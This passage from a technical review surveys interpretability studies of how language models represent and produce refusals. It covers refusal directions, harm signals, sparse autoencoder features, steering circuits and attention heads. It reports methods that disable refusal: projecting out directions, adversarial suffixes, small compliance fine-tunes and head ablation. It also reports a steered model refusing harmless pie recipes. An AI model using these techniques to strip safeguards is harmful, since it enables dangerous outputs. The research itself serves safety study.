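A cone could still surround a single direction. Suppose only one direction, $u$, matters to the model, and it lies midway between two perpendicular vectors. Each vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $u$, so adding either one also adds some of $u$. If an activation lies along $u$, projecting out either vector removes half of its component along $u$. With $n$ perpendicular vectors spread evenly around $u$, projecting out one removes only $1/n$. In five dimensions that is a fifth, which may be enough to stop a refusal if the model was close to its threshold, but probably not otherwise. The larger cones are therefore harder, though not impossible, to explain by one underlying direction.

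Wollschläger and colleagues tested more directly whether refusal directions are independent. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, then projected each out of the activations in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still be linked, because later layers may compute one from the other.

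They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if projecting out one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Using a loss term that enforced this as closely as possible, they found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each worked far better than a random vector, though later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four together did better than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement, as expected if they were versions of the same signal.

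These results show that several independent interventions can each disable refusal, but not that the model uses each direction when it refuses an ordinary request. To test whether text can affect the first independent direction, the researchers optimised adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens appended to a request, to suppress it. The suffixes succeeded in 36% of cases, about as often as projecting the direction out, so inputs can affect this direction, at least when designed to. The training was also biased towards the original finding, because all the directions were learned from the same target replies, which the researchers had produced by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

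Later work therefore supports the claim that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, but not that it is the only one that can. The 2026 comparison of eleven kinds of refusal is consistent with this. The directions it found differed, but steering with them led to the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues studied whether the direction represents harm or refusal, which is a separate question from how many directions there are. They used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

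At each layer, they first averaged the activations for the two ordinary cases, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then scored the activation $h$ of each unusual request by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The answer depended on the token position, as the table shows.

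| Unusual request | Closer match at the last token of the request | Closer match at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, they group by whether the model will refuse. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by refusal appears in early layers, but in Llama 2 it appears only in later layers.

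The table shows averages, and individual requests follow the pattern less closely. Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the last token of the request, averaged over layers, to detect harmful requests. This detector recognised 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, the two newer models represented many of these requests as harmless. Some wrong answers may therefore come from failing to recognise harm, and others from recognising it but not refusing.

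Removing the post-instruction tokens from the prompt also lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This fits the idea that models form much of the refusal signal at those tokens. But a prompt without them is malformed, which may itself change how the model behaves, and the models still refused most harmful requests.

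The researchers then computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

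Both directions can cause refusals, so ordinary requests can't show whether they do so in different ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. An unaltered model answers "No" for a request about turning off the lights. Adding the harmfulness direction in Qwen2 tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as it should if the model now represented the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

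The opposite effects are good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no influence on the model's assessment of harm. "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the refusal direction may push the model directly towards it. The model could then answer "No" whether or not its assessment had changed. Gemma's reply about the dangers of yoga is similarly ambiguous. The vector may have made the model judge yoga to be dangerous, or it may have started a refusal for which the model then wrote a typical justification.

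The distinction helps explain why some attacks succeed, since a model can stop refusing while keeping much of the information that a request is harmful. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases left the harmfulness score high. Attempts to persuade the model sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. After the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, although their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

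Arditi and colleagues' direction comes from the post-instruction tokens, so on this evidence it is mostly a signal to refuse, even though they computed it from harmful and harmless requests. Their finding that it affects behaviour still holds, but a low value along it does not show that the model has found the request harmless.

### Features for harm and features for refusal

A direction may also bundle together several simpler signals. To separate them, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used networks that break an activation $z$ into parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a large dictionary of learned vectors $v_k$, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

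$$z = b + \sum_k A_k v_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $A_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Most features have zero strength at any one time. Researchers often find that a feature responds to a recognisable topic or word, which makes it easier to interpret than a whole activation.

Yeo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs published by other groups. At each layer, they kept the ten features whose vectors were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each of these features affected the first token of the reply, and kept the top twenty overall. Choosing by attribution alone worked poorly because it measures effects on only the first token, and it often yielded features unrelated to refusal. Choosing by alignment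 alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Using both criteria, they found small sets of features whose suppression made the models answer harmful requests.

Yeo and colleagues repeated the feature search for each of seven categories of harmful request to separate harm from refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, while others were specific to certain categories. Suppressing the shared features removed refusals much more effectively than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category those came from. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did very little. They interpret the shared features as close to the refusal itself, and the specific ones as representing particular kinds of harm, such as drugs or violence, that trigger it.

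They tested that order by suppressing the harm features. The measured suppression of the refusal features was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 when they suppressed random features. The probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Harm features therefore help to activate refusal features, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are separate signals and that the first can cause the second. The two studies may have found different representations of harm, though. Zhao and colleagues point out that the SAE features often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt, whereas their own direction represents the harmfulness of the whole request.

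Yeo and colleagues considered only features aligned with the refusal direction, so their SAE study does not show whether refusal has parts that lie far from it. They also chose features for their main comparison on the same requests that they tested them on, because they wanted to explain those refusals, not test whether the features would generalise. Within these limits, the study breaks the direction into more specific signals without contradicting the finding that the direction controls refusal.

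### From the direction to the reply

Steering adds a vector at one layer, and the model produces its next word many layers later. Cheng and colleagues traced what happens in between in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B (with its reasoning mode off).

They used the multi-token version of attribution patching described earlier, which scores each connection at the positions where steered and unsteered runs on the same text predict different next tokens. For harmful requests that a model normally refuses but answers when steered, they applied the method first to the steered reply and then to the unsteered refusal. They did the same for harmless requests that the model refused only when steered. Averaging over whole replies reduces the dependence on the first word, which was a weakness of the SAE search.

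The researchers needed only about a tenth of the connections to recover 85% of steering's effect on the logit difference. These circuits had about 900 connections in Gemma (10% of the total), 13,500 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 in Qwen (8%). When the researchers kept only the connections outside the circuit, they recovered almost nothing. Even Gemma's circuit has far more connections than a person could easily inspect. The totals count only connections from the steering layer onwards, so the circuits show how a model uses the direction but not how it computes the direction from a request.

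Cheng and colleagues then asked whether other steering vectors use the same connections. For Gemma and Llama, they trained two more vectors at the same layer as the difference-in-means one, the first to make desired replies more probable and the second on pairs of desired and undesired replies. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits were nearly the same. The connections shared by any two circuits consistently made up around 90% or more of the smaller one. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of the network would share only about 10%.

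Circuits can share most of their connections and still work differently, so the researchers also swapped circuits between steering vectors. They steered with one vector while allowing only the circuit found for another vector to respond. Every combination recovered most of the effect.

Part of this similarity may come from how Cheng and colleagues made the vectors. They applied all three at the same layer and took the compliant training replies from a model steered with the difference-in-means vector. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions would be a harder test, but Cheng and colleagues did not trace them. For now, their result shows that a low cosine similarity between two refusal vectors is weak evidence that the model processes them differently.

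Most of the entries in each vector mattered little, which helps explain how such different vectors could act alike. The researchers zeroed the entries with the smallest estimated effect on the outcome, and could remove about 85% of them in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the steering effect. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors more than chance would predict. Two vectors can therefore be similar in the entries that affect refusal but differ in almost all the others, which lowers their cosine similarity because it is computed from every entry.

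Removing refusals also took less of the vector than causing them. In Llama, a version with nine non-zero entries out of 3,072 still led the model to answer 82.7% of the harmful requests in another benchmark, compared with 87.2% for the full vector. But when the same version was added to make the model refuse harmless requests, the model still answered 95.5% of them, compared with 3% for the full vector. The claim that the same direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal leaves out this difference.

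### What heads copy and where they look

A steering vector can change which tokens an attention head attends to, through the head's queries and keys, or what the head copies from those tokens, through its values. Few of the strongest connections in the circuits led to queries or keys. Together, queries and keys received none of the top 100 connections in Gemma, under 8% of the strongest connections in Llama and under 6% in Qwen. Of Gemma's top 100, 50 led to MLPs, 34 directly to the unembedding and 16 to values.

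Cheng and colleagues checked this by blocking each route. For every new token, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention scores. They then ran it with steering but forced every head to use the stored scores, so the vector could not change which tokens any head attended to. They blocked changes to the values in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to either the values or the MLPs. This removes the vector's direct effect but leaves its indirect effects through earlier components. The table gives the share of requests that the models answered under each condition, in the order Gemma, Llama, Qwen. Successful steering makes the first figure close to zero and the second high.

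| Blocked route | Harmless requests answered when steered to refuse (%) | Harmful requests answered when steered to comply (%) | Average loss of steering effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3, 2 | 80, 85, 83 | – |
| Attention scores (QK) | 3, 14, 7 | 74, 70, 70 | 8.83 |
| Values (OV) | 57, 99, 49 | 6, 25, 33 | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on values | 35, 89, 19 | 20, 47, 37 | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29, 53, 62 | 57, 9, 50 | 45.17 |

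Freezing all the attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 percentage points on average, though the reduction reached 15 points for harmful requests in Llama. Freezing the values reduced it by 64 points, and in Llama it almost completely stopped steering from causing refusals. Steering for refusal therefore works mainly through what heads copy. It also depends heavily on MLPs, which received about half of the strongest connections in all three models. Cheng and colleagues leave studying the MLPs more closely to future work, so much of how the direction produces a reply is still unexplained.

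The algebra of a single head shows why the attention scores matter so little here. Let $s$ be the steering vector, added with strength $\alpha$ at every position. Before the head reads position $j$, layer normalisation multiplies the vector there by a number $c_j$ and by a fixed list of learned weights $\gamma$, entry by entry. The output of the head then splits into two parts:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c_j\, W_O W_V (\gamma \odot x_j) \; + \; \alpha \Big( \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c_j \Big)\, W_O W_V (\gamma \odot s)$$

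The first part is what the head copies from the text. The second is the direct contribution of steering. The request can change the strength of this contribution, through the bracketed sum, but its direction depends only on $s$ and the head's weights. Cheng and colleagues call $W_O W_V (\gamma \odot s)$ the head's steering value vector.

Suppose the steering vector $s$ is added at every position, and a head gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another. Ignoring normalisation, the head copies $0.7s + 0.3s = s$. Any other split would give the same result, because the shares always add up to 1. Freezing attention therefore has a small effect partly because the steering is applied at every position. In an ordinary refusal, the signal may be strong at a few tokens and weak at the rest, and then how a head distributes its attention would affect how much of the signal it copies.

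To see what the heads contribute, the researchers compared each steering value vector with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. The best matches are the tokens whose scores the vector would raise most if it went directly to the output. For one head in Gemma, they included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and all three steering vectors gave similar words for this head. Applying the logit lens directly to the trained steering vector behind this list gave no meaningful words, and neither did applying it to the difference-in-means vector in Llama. A direction that looks meaningless at the layer where it enters can therefore become readable after a head's OV circuit transforms it.

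The words are suggestive, but the researchers selected them from the twenty best matches for each head, and the full lists contain many unrelated tokens and fragments. Some heads also worked against the rest. One head in Gemma had a strongly negative effect on steering, and its vector yielded harm-related words only after the researchers reversed its sign. It removed some of what other heads added to the stream. A refusal vector's effect on the reply is therefore the net result of the heads' contributions.

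In these experiments, the researchers supply the vector. In an ordinary refusal, heads must first gather the signal from the request, and their attention does seem to matter at that stage. When Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix to harmful requests in a small Qwen model, the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request, and the direction almost disappeared from the model's activations.

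## Which heads build up the refusal direction

A refusal signal at the post-instruction tokens must begin with attention heads that bring information there from the request. Researchers have searched for these heads since 2023 and have reported from six to more than a hundred, partly because they counted different things.

### Six heads in Llama 2

In December 2023, researchers used activation patching on Llama 2 7B Chat with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. Each request was "Tell me how to make a …" completed with an object, such as a bomb or a virus in the harmful set and a pie or a teddy bear in the harmless set. They padded the start of shorter prompts so that the object's last token and the template tokens after it had the same positions in every prompt. They measured refusal as the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure", which separated the two sets cleanly.

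The researchers first copied the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one position at a time. Two of the effects were easy to explain. Patching early layers at the object's position in effect changed "pie" to "bomb", and patching late layers at the last position copied an output the model had already worked out. The surprising effect came from patching layers 5 to 15 at a template token just after the request, the opening bracket of the closing instruction tag. When the researchers patched layer 9 at this token, the model refused but still described the request as one about making a pie, so the patch had transferred a signal to refuse without the object that caused it.

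Most of the effect at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, six of which scored above a small threshold. Copying only these six heads' outputs from a harmful run produced a weak refusal, and doubling the copied outputs produced an explicit one.

The model could also keep refusing after the signal that started the refusal was gone. In one conversation, the researchers altered the model's activations, and it declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that such food could cause harm or promote unhealthy eating. The user objected that pies are harmless. The researchers had stopped altering activations by then, but the model still declined to help with a high-calorie pie and offered tips for a healthy one. Later heads could attend to the first refusal because it was now part of the conversation.

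The researchers also computed a difference-in-means vector from the outputs of each of the six heads. The vectors were similar, so the researchers averaged them into one direction. Adding this direction at the bracket in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could make the model answer harmful ones. The similarity suggests that the heads have much the same function, rather than each detecting a different kind of harm. But all the harmful requests concerned dangerous objects, so the experiment could not have revealed a head that responds only to fraud, for example.

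The researchers proposed that the model computes a harmfulness feature in its early and middle layers, and that later layers combine this feature with the content of the request to write the reply. Zhao and colleagues later found harmfulness represented at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template, which broadly supports this order. The signal at the bracket, which lies between these positions, could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the model refused every harmful request in the set and no harmless one.

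### Why taking the six heads out did not stop refusal

The researchers also tried twice to stop refusals of harmful requests by suppressing the six heads, but the model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

This result can be reconciled with the success of subtracting the heads' average direction if other components also write along that direction. Suppose the model refuses when the total along the direction exceeds 3, and that on a harmful request the six heads supply 4 and other components supply another 4.

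- On a harmless request with a total of 0, patching in the six heads raises the total to 4, and the model refuses.
- On a harmful request, removing the six heads lowers the total from 8 to 4, and the model still refuses.
- Subtracting a vector of length 6 lowers the total from 8 to 2, and the model answers.

Subtraction works on the total, regardless of which components produced it. This is the OR gate described earlier, and the six heads are one of its inputs.

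Alternatively, later components might have made up for the missing heads, or heads at other positions might have read the dangerous word directly without using the bracket. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. They also covered only one model and mainly one prompt format, although four of the refusal heads also appeared in preliminary tests with other formats.

### Withholding a forbidden answer

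Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied a related behaviour in the same model. Their prompts told Llama 2 to answer truthfully in one word, but banned a particular word. When asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, for example, banning "California" makes the two instructions conflict, while banning "Florida" does not. Banning the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The model withholds the answer because it was instructed to, not because the answer is harmful, so the heads involved may not be the ones behind safety refusals.

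The researchers divided the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. They scored each term $r_i$ by moving it from a conflicting prompt $c$ into the matching prompt without a conflict, $n$:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_a\Big( r_i(c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(n) \Big) - L_a\Big( \sum_j r_j(n) \Big) \Big]$$

Here $L_a$ gives the log-odds of the correct answer $a$ for a given residual stream. A negative score means the component helps suppress the answer. The swap changes only the final sum, so the score measures only the component's direct contribution.

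Swapping the top 35 terms, which came from 28 heads and 7 MLPs, suppressed the correct answer as strongly as swapping all 1,057. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34 terms, although they have more components. More than 35 components take part, however. Terms further down the ranking added to the suppression and those at the very end reduced it, so the terms outside the top 35 cancelled out overall.

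The ten most important heads gave on average 19.6% of their attention to the banned word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. Their OV circuits also tended to lower the score of whatever word they read. When given a word's embedding, these circuits lowered that word's log-odds by 1.22 more than those of other words on average, while the other heads' circuits raised that word's log-odds slightly.

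Individual heads differed widely from these averages. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the banned word, while another in the top dozen gave it 0.04%, less than some heads unrelated to the suppression. Many heads also attended more to the banned word when it was the correct answer, so the ban alone can't explain their attention. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how any of these heads directs its attention.

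The researchers found that some heads follow unreliable rules. One head tended to attend to "California" whether or not the prompt banned it. When the prompt banned "floor", the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. This fell to 17.7% after the researchers changed the system message to describe an assistant "from California". Restoring the normal output of the top suppressing head raised the probability to 37.3%, restoring the top three raised it to 59.9%, and restoring four MLPs as well raised it to 94.3%, so these components caused most of the drop. The same trick worked on the 13B model, but the researchers found no version that worked on the 70B model.

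A short list of heads can therefore reproduce a behaviour without explaining how it works. Safety refusals could depend on a similar mixture of rules, and heads that write along the same direction might then be implementing different rules.

### Attention and MLPs before the refusal layer

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) took the difference-in-means direction at one layer and asked which earlier components had produced it, whereas the 2023 experiments started with components and arrived at a direction. They counted each MLP as one component and all the attention heads in a layer together as another, called an attention sublayer. If the direction comes from layer $l^*$, there are $2l^* + 1$ upstream components, including the embedding.

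To test a set of components, the researchers projected the refusal direction out of each component's output before it joined the residual stream. They compared the resulting attack success rate (ASR) with the rate after projecting the direction out of the whole stream at layer $l^*$. They started with every upstream component and dropped those that contributed least, judging first by the stream's projection onto the direction and then by the ASR on validation requests. The table gives the results on 512 new requests.

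| Model | Upstream components | Attention sublayers kept | MLPs kept | Share kept (%) | Steering effect retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 48.1 | 88.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 37.9 | 96.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 28.6 | 100.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 28.2 | 90.9 |

As a check, the researchers projected the direction out of only the components they had dropped. The ASR was 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so the dropped components in the last two models also carry some of the refusal signal.

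To see what each component contributed, Siu and colleagues projected the difference-in-means of its output, $r_c$, onto the refusal direction $r^*$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}$$

These contributions add up to 1 across all upstream components. The selected components accounted for only 50 to 63% of the direction, and the rest came from many small contributions by other components. A set of components can therefore be large enough to control refusal while supplying little more than half of the direction.

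Attention sublayers made the largest single contributions in all four models, while the MLPs made smaller ones over many layers. MLPs outnumber attention sublayers by 32 to 13 in the table, but the two results come from different measurements. The contribution $\alpha_c$ depends on how much a component's output changes between harmful and harmless requests, whereas projection removes everything the component writes along the direction.

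Most of the selected MLPs wrote about as much along the refusal direction on harmless requests as on harmful ones. They resemble head C in the earlier worked example, which wrote the same vector every time. Several attention sublayers wrote along the direction on harmful requests, but on harmless ones they wrote almost nothing along it or wrote against it. Attention therefore supplies most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, while the MLPs raise the total on both. Removing the MLPs' constant contribution can bring a harmful request below the refusal threshold even if the MLPs don't respond to harm.

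This may also explain a puzzling result in Qwen. Two of its selected MLPs had negative contributions, which Siu and colleagues interpret as writing against the refusal direction. Leaving such an MLP out of the intervention lowered the ASR by about 10 percentage points, although under that interpretation this should have made little difference or even raised the ASR. An MLP that writes towards refusal on every request, and slightly more on harmless ones, would produce both the negative contribution and the drop in ASR. So a negative contribution need not mean that the MLP makes a refusal less likely.

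In Mistral and Qwen, a single attention sublayer seven to ten layers before $l^*$ contributed more than many later components. Its output must have stayed largely intact in the residual stream. The early heads in Llama 2 fit this pattern, since their signal at the bracket still had an effect several layers later.

The selected sets are not unique. Removing any single upstream component made almost no difference until the search had dropped most of the others. Depending on the stopping threshold, the search kept between 20 and 56% of the upstream components. Siu and colleagues report that the ASR stayed within about five points across these settings, but their figures show a larger drop for the loosest threshold in the first stage, from 92.4 to 74.0% in Phi. When they broke ties between components at random, a core of 8 to 12 components appeared in every run, and another 3 to 9 appeared only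 in some runs.

The researchers also make a second claim about sparsity, that only about half of the direction's entries matter. Using these entries alone, the selected components kept 86 to 99% of the full steering effect. However, the researchers picked the largest entries until they covered about 95% of the direction's squared length. A vector of random, normally distributed entries would need about 55% of its entries to reach the same coverage, so half is only slightly fewer than expected by chance. As a control, they rotated the direction at random and found that it no longer worked. But a randomly rotated direction has almost no overlap with the original, so it would probably fail even with all of its entries.

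### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

These searches for refusal heads all compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so a head they identified might contribute to refusals for any reason. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by adding requests that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer.

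The researchers wrote prompts in sets of four. One set consists of questions about how to find a phone number. The first question is about a character in a novel, so no answer exists. The second is about a named private individual, so the model should refuse for safety. The other two are controls, about the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers kept 213 sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each that the researchers had fine-tuned to make both kinds of refusal.

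Subtracting the controls gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer where they were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers defined a common direction halfway between the two and report that each had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto it. This second figure adds no new evidence, because it follows from the first:

$$\hat{d}_K \cdot \hat{d}_{\text{common}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos(\hat{d}_K, \hat{d}_S)}{2}}$$

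Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71. The cosine similarity itself is high enough to show that the two kinds of refusal share much of their signal.

The researchers then scored every head by how much its output along each direction changed between refused prompts and their controls. Most heads scored close to zero on both directions. The high-scoring heads tended to score high on both, though a smaller group scored high on only one. Some of the heads that earlier studies linked to harm may therefore help the model decline requests in general.

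In the three fine-tuned models, removing the five heads that contributed most to the common direction weakened the signal along it more than removing random heads did. Copying the five heads' outputs from refused prompts into the controls strengthened the signal. The researchers also removed the ten heads that wrote most strongly along the part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals lack. This generally weakened the signal along that part, more so on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts. In Gemma, however, it strengthened that signal on safety prompts, so the separation was less clean.

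These interventions measured the signal along a direction, not whether the model still refused. The researchers chose these heads because the heads wrote along that direction, so it is unsurprising that removing them weakened the signal. The result does show that later components did not fully compensate for the loss, but the model may not need these heads to refuse.

Son and colleagues describe a model as first committing to refuse and later specifying the reason. The common direction appears by the early or middle layers, while the part specific to knowledge refusals stays close to zero until the last few layers. The logit lens shows that the common direction at the last layer promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separates words about what is currently available from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

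The positions of the heads fit this account less well. In Llama and Qwen, the five strongest common heads were in the last fifth of the layers, which is late if the model commits to refusing before it specifies a reason. In Gemma, they were between 12 and 60% of the way through the layers. The late heads may only produce the opening words of a refusal that earlier components have already determined. Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers because of this risk.

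The overlap was also lopsided. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs, with 80 to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared signal. The knowledge probes may instead have learned to detect invented names, which would not help them with requests about real people.

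### Heads sorted by their response to attacks

A head that normally responds to harm may behave differently when an attacker rewrites a request to avoid refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) sorts heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B by this difference. It compares harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and rewritten versions of those refused requests that succeeded as attacks. Successful attacks were rare, and about 10,000 attempts produced only 176 usable pairs of refused and rewritten requests for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

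The researchers took the refusal direction at a middle layer and traced it back through each head's OV circuit to find the direction in that head's output that should increase the refusal signal later. They scored each head by how much it wrote along this direction at the end of the instruction. They then compared the score distributions for different inputs using the overlap coefficient, which is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

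The researchers counted a head as sensitive to harm if the overlap between its scores on harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5. They then divided these heads by what happened under attack.

| Head's score under attack | Name in the study | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to its score on plain harmful requests | Harmful-salient | 80 | 43 |
| Lower | Adversarially compromised | 21 | 20 |
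| Higher | Safety-aligned | 17 | 19 |
| Not sensitive to harm | – | 298 | 398 |

More than 60% of the adversarially compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads were mainly in layers 5 to 12. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing. In Llama 2, the safety-aligned heads are in much the same layers as the six heads from 2023, though nobody has shown that they are the same heads.

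The layers are less certain than they may appear in the table. To get the direction for each earlier layer, the published algorithm sums the versions traced through the heads of the layer above. It leaves out the direct path, in which the residual stream carries a head's output forward unchanged. The score for a head in layer 0 therefore reflects only its influence through a chain of heads in every intervening layer, with no contribution from MLPs. The result for the earliest layers depends most on this approximation.

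The classification shows that heads sensitive to harm differ in how they respond to attacks. Well over half respond to harmful requests in much the same way with or without an attack, while two smaller groups shift in opposite directions under attack. A researcher who tested only requests without an attack would have put all of these heads in one category.

### Six heads, a third of the components, a tenth of the connections

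Several of these studies describe refusal as sparse, but they count different units and use different tests. The table includes Cheng and colleagues' circuits, which begin where the refusal direction enters the network.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number selected | What the selection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 experiments, 2023 | Heads acting at one token | 6 of 1,024 (0.6%) | Cause a refusal, at double strength |
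| Wang and colleagues | Direct outputs at the last token | 35 of 1,057 (3%) | Suppress a banned answer |
| Siu and colleagues | Attention sublayers and MLPs before one layer | 10–13 of 27–39 (28–48%) | Stop refusals when the direction is projected out of them |
| Yin and colleagues | Heads up to one middle layer | 118 of 416 (28%) and 82 of 480 (17%) | Tell harmful from harmless requests |
| Cheng and colleagues | Connections after the steering layer | 8–11% | Recover 85% of steering's effect on the logit difference |

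Each attention sublayer in Llama 2 7B contains 32 heads. A search over sublayers counts the whole sublayer whether one head carries the refusal signal or all 32 do. The six heads from 2023 belong to at most six sublayers. A result of "a third of the components" is therefore compatible with anything from a handful of important heads to hundreds.

A small share of a network's connections can involve a much larger share of its components. If a model has 100 components, each connected to every later one, it has 4,950 connections. A tenth of these is 495, enough for each component to have nearly ten on average, because every connection joins two components. Cheng and colleagues' circuits could therefore be sparse in connections and still include almost every head.

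The tests differ, as do the units. Patching six heads into a harmless run shows what is enough to start a refusal, while projecting the direction out of a set of components shows what is enough to stop one. If refusal works like an OR gate, stopping it takes more components than starting it. Both results fit this pattern, since suppressing six heads in Llama 2 did not stop refusals, and stopping them in the newer models required altering 10 to 13 whole components. The comparison is loose because the models are different and the newer study did not test individual heads.

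## Whether removing heads removes refusal

When researchers suppressed six refusal heads in Llama 2 7B Chat in 2023, the model still refused. In 2024, another team reported that ablating a single head in the same model made it answer most of the harmful requests they tried. Researchers have continued to report both kinds of result. It is unclear whether an attacker could stop a model from refusing by switching off a few heads, or whether a developer could preserve refusal by protecting those heads.

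### Scoring a head by what its loss changes

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for safety heads, meaning heads whose ablation makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, another chat model fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Generating full replies after ablating each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads would have taken an estimated 850 hours on one graphics processor. They therefore ranked the heads with a cheaper measure, the Safety Head Important Score (Ships). For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, it compares the next-token probabilities of the intact model, $p$, with those of the model after the head's ablation, $p_{-h}$:

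$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\Vert\,p_{-h}(q)\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues reason that an aligned model refuses harmful requests in similar ways, so a large change in its probabilities probably moves it towards compliance. But KL divergence does not show the direction of the change, so a head could also score high if removing it made the model open with "Sorry" instead of "I cannot", or write nonsense. The score can therefore only identify candidate heads, and researchers need to read or classify full replies to confirm them.

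The researchers ablated heads in two ways. In the first, they multiplied a head's query or key matrix by a number close to zero, so that no token matches better than another. This produces uniform attention, in which the head attends equally to every token it can see. In the second, they multiplied the value matrix by a number close to zero, which shrinks the head's whole output to almost nothing and is nearly the same as zero ablation.

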